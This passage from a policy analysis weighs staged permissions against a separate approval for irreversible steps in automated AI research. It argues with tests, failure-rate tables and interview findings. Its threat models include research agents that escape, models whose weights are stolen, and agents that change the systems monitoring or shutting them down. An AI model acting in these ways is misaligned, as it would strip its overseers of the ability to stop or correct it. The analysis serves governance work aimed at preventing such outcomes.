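Field and colleagues also describe a "specification problem": the more precisely people define a threshold, the less closely it matches the danger they fear. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but a model may reach the score without being able to run a research programme. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody can measure it reliably.

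The counts are not from a representative survey of the profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, 10 of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. People who worry about automated research are probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers were. All the interviews took place before the acceleration of 2026.

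The specification problem affects pathways too, because a trigger is a kind of red line. However, a single red line with a drastic response has to be in the right place from the start. A pathway can attach small responses, such as an extra audit, to several imperfect readings and replace any readings that stop working. Two of the interviewees asked for roughly this kind of rule, one that adapts as capabilities change.

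### Four tests for a pathway

A decision suits a pathway if it passes four tests.

1. The warning comes before the failure. Some signpost has to change while the current stage still meets its objective.
2. The response is faster than the change. The time from the trigger to the failure threshold has to be longer than the lead time.
3. Stopping works. When the company stops the agents, the harm has to stop too, and people must be able to return to an earlier way of working.
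4. Someone will act. A named person or body needs the power to respond and the will to use it when the response is expensive.

Flood plans for a slowly rising sea usually pass the first three. London's difficulty is with the fourth.

A pathway fails if any one of these four conditions fails, so each has to hold more reliably than one might first think. If each holds in 90% of dangerous cases, and failures are independent, all four hold in only about 66% of them (0.9⁴).

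| How often each condition holds | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% |

In the earlier two-period example, a regulator that would learn of the danger anyway could accept a failure rate of 5.3% if failure caused a loss of 100, but only 0.5% if it caused a loss of 1,000. Conditions that hold 99% of the time are good enough for the smaller loss but not for the larger one. If the conditions tended to fail together, the combined failure rate would be lower, but never below the rate for the weakest condition.

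The four stages of the illustrative permission therefore get different answers. The ratings are judgements.

| Stage | Warning first? | Response fast enough? | Does stopping work? | Will someone act? | Best form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Pathway |
| 2. Delegated projects | Mostly | Yes, if prepared | Yes, if people can take over | Probably, if permission expires | Pathway |
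| 3. Agent-led programmes | Partly | Only with a speed cap and prepared safeguards | Not after theft or escape | Doubtful | Pathway for reversible work only |
| 4. Successor development | Not reliably | Probably not | Unproven | Perhaps, but too late | Separate decision |

At Stage 1, a person checks every result, so a falling catch rate shows up while the mistakes are still small. If the company has to stop the agents, programmers go back to writing more code by hand.

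Agents at Stage 2 may work for days between checks, but planted actions and computing alarms can still give early warning. Managers may not want to stop projects that their schedules depend on. Automatic expiry helps because permission ends without a manager having to withdraw it.

The answer starts to change at Stage 3. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method. If *r* is 1.4, the suggested trigger would come only about three months before the failure threshold, which is the full term of a Stage 3 permission. A speed cap and prepared safeguards could make the response fast enough. The company could also stop a research programme and go back to having people choose the research questions, but it could not take back a stolen model.

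Probably no one would act in time at Stage 3, either. Fist and colleagues say the US government lacks the institutions to follow the technical developments or coordinate a response. As a minimum, they would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $84 million a year. They cite a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, which would leave little time to build an agency. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

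Companies sometimes act without being forced. Amodei says Anthropic's delay in training its next model helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But the company's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors to keep releasing models. According to Parekh, Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

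Stage 4 fails the tests. Evaluators must wait until a successor exists to learn much of what it can do, and by then it may already be dangerous. If it tries to escape, people may have only hours to respond. The company would need hundreds of successful trials to show that it could reliably stop such a system. The answer therefore changes from yes to no during Stage 3, at the first step whose effects the company could not reverse.

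### A separate decision for irreversible steps

The regulator could therefore use a mixed design. Reversible work would follow the pathway, while any step that nobody can undo would need a separate decision and stronger proof. Fist and colleagues offer some support for this, since they want early policy to target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. A first list of such steps might be:

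- training a successor that agents have designed;
- publishing the weights of a model that agents helped to build, or sharing them outside the company;
- letting research agents change the systems that monitor them or shut them down;
- deleting the last trusted older model, or dismissing the last team of people who could take over.

On the pathway, a company would qualify by meeting the published readings. For a listed step, it would have to show that the chance of being unable to stop or contain the result was below a fixed limit, such as 0.5%. Independent evaluators would check the evidence. A good record at Stage 3 would show that the company was competent, but not that the successor was safe. If the case fell short, the company could not take the step.

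Amodei's waiting period is usefully placed between finishing a model and using it to improve the next one. In 60 to 90 days, evaluators could learn a good deal about whether the model should work on a successor. But a waiting period alone would let that work begin once the time ran out, whereas the mixed design would require someone to approve it first.

This resembles the one-time licence, except that it covers only a few steps and each successor needs its own approval. It also answers one of Winter and Bullock's main objections to strict precaution, that people who apply it ignore the harm of refusing. If a successor could plausibly lead to a cure sooner, the regulator would count the lives saved and accept a higher failure rate. Winter and Bullock accept that this kind of precaution might be compatible with their own approach.

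Probably no company could meet a 0.5% limit today, so the Future of Life Institute would get something close to a ban on successor development. Companies could continue most of their current work under lighter rules.

### Can anyone identify the irreversible step?

Critics can object that people will recognise the irreversible step only after taking it. Self-improvement may come through many small gains, so a company might make 50 routine changes without noticing that the 37th had made its system impossible to correct. Scientists meeting in Beijing declared that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval, but Clymer and colleagues find it unclear what would count as meaningful approval. In the Associated Press report that Fortune republished, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that for years developers have used one generation of models to help write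 the code for the next.

The mixed design requires a list of actions, so nobody has to identify the moment when AI becomes dangerous. An auditor can date actions such as starting a training run or publishing weights. For less obvious cases, the regulator could treat a change as irreversible until the company has rehearsed undoing it. Before letting agents rewrite its training software, for example, a company would have to restore the old version and train a small model with it. An agency could update the list, as Winter and Bullock recommend for legal definitions.

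The objection still holds for some gradual changes. A flaw can enter training data weeks before anyone notices, and a Stage 3 programme could produce a far more capable model by accident. In either case the company would have done something irreversible without taking any listed step. Limits on the size of Stage 3 training runs would reduce this risk. A longer list would too, but if 20 steps each needed a two-week review and the company took them one at a time, it would spend 40 weeks waiting.

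### Does each permission make the next harder to refuse?

Suppose Stage 4 would do 3 units more harm than good. Refusing it at the outset would cause no losses, so the regulator would refuse. By the end of Stage 3, the company has built data centres, let researchers go and promised products to customers, so a refusal would now cause 4 units of losses. A regulator that counts these losses will approve Stage 4, although it is as dangerous as before.

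Companies may well become dependent in this way. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can complete whole research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory arrangements in general are harder to change than people expect.

A ban would avoid the problem only if it came before companies invested, and the leading companies already let agents run whole projects without anyone's permission. Without a pathway, they would become just as dependent, and officials would have no regular opportunity to refuse. The objection is therefore a good argument for setting the Stage 4 limit before granting any Stage 2 permission, not for leaving companies alone.

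The regulator could also announce that it will ignore any loss a company suffers because it assumed approval. In the example, the regulator would then leave out the loss of 4 and refuse, as it would have at the start. Companies that believe the rule will have less reason to build up such losses, although ignoring real losses looks wasteful in a single case. A separate body should make the decision, so that nobody has to admit that an earlier permission was a mistake.

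Even a separate body would face pressure from people who stand to lose from a refusal. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so public investors now have a direct interest in what the company is allowed to do next. Their number will probably grow, which is a reason to set the limit soon.
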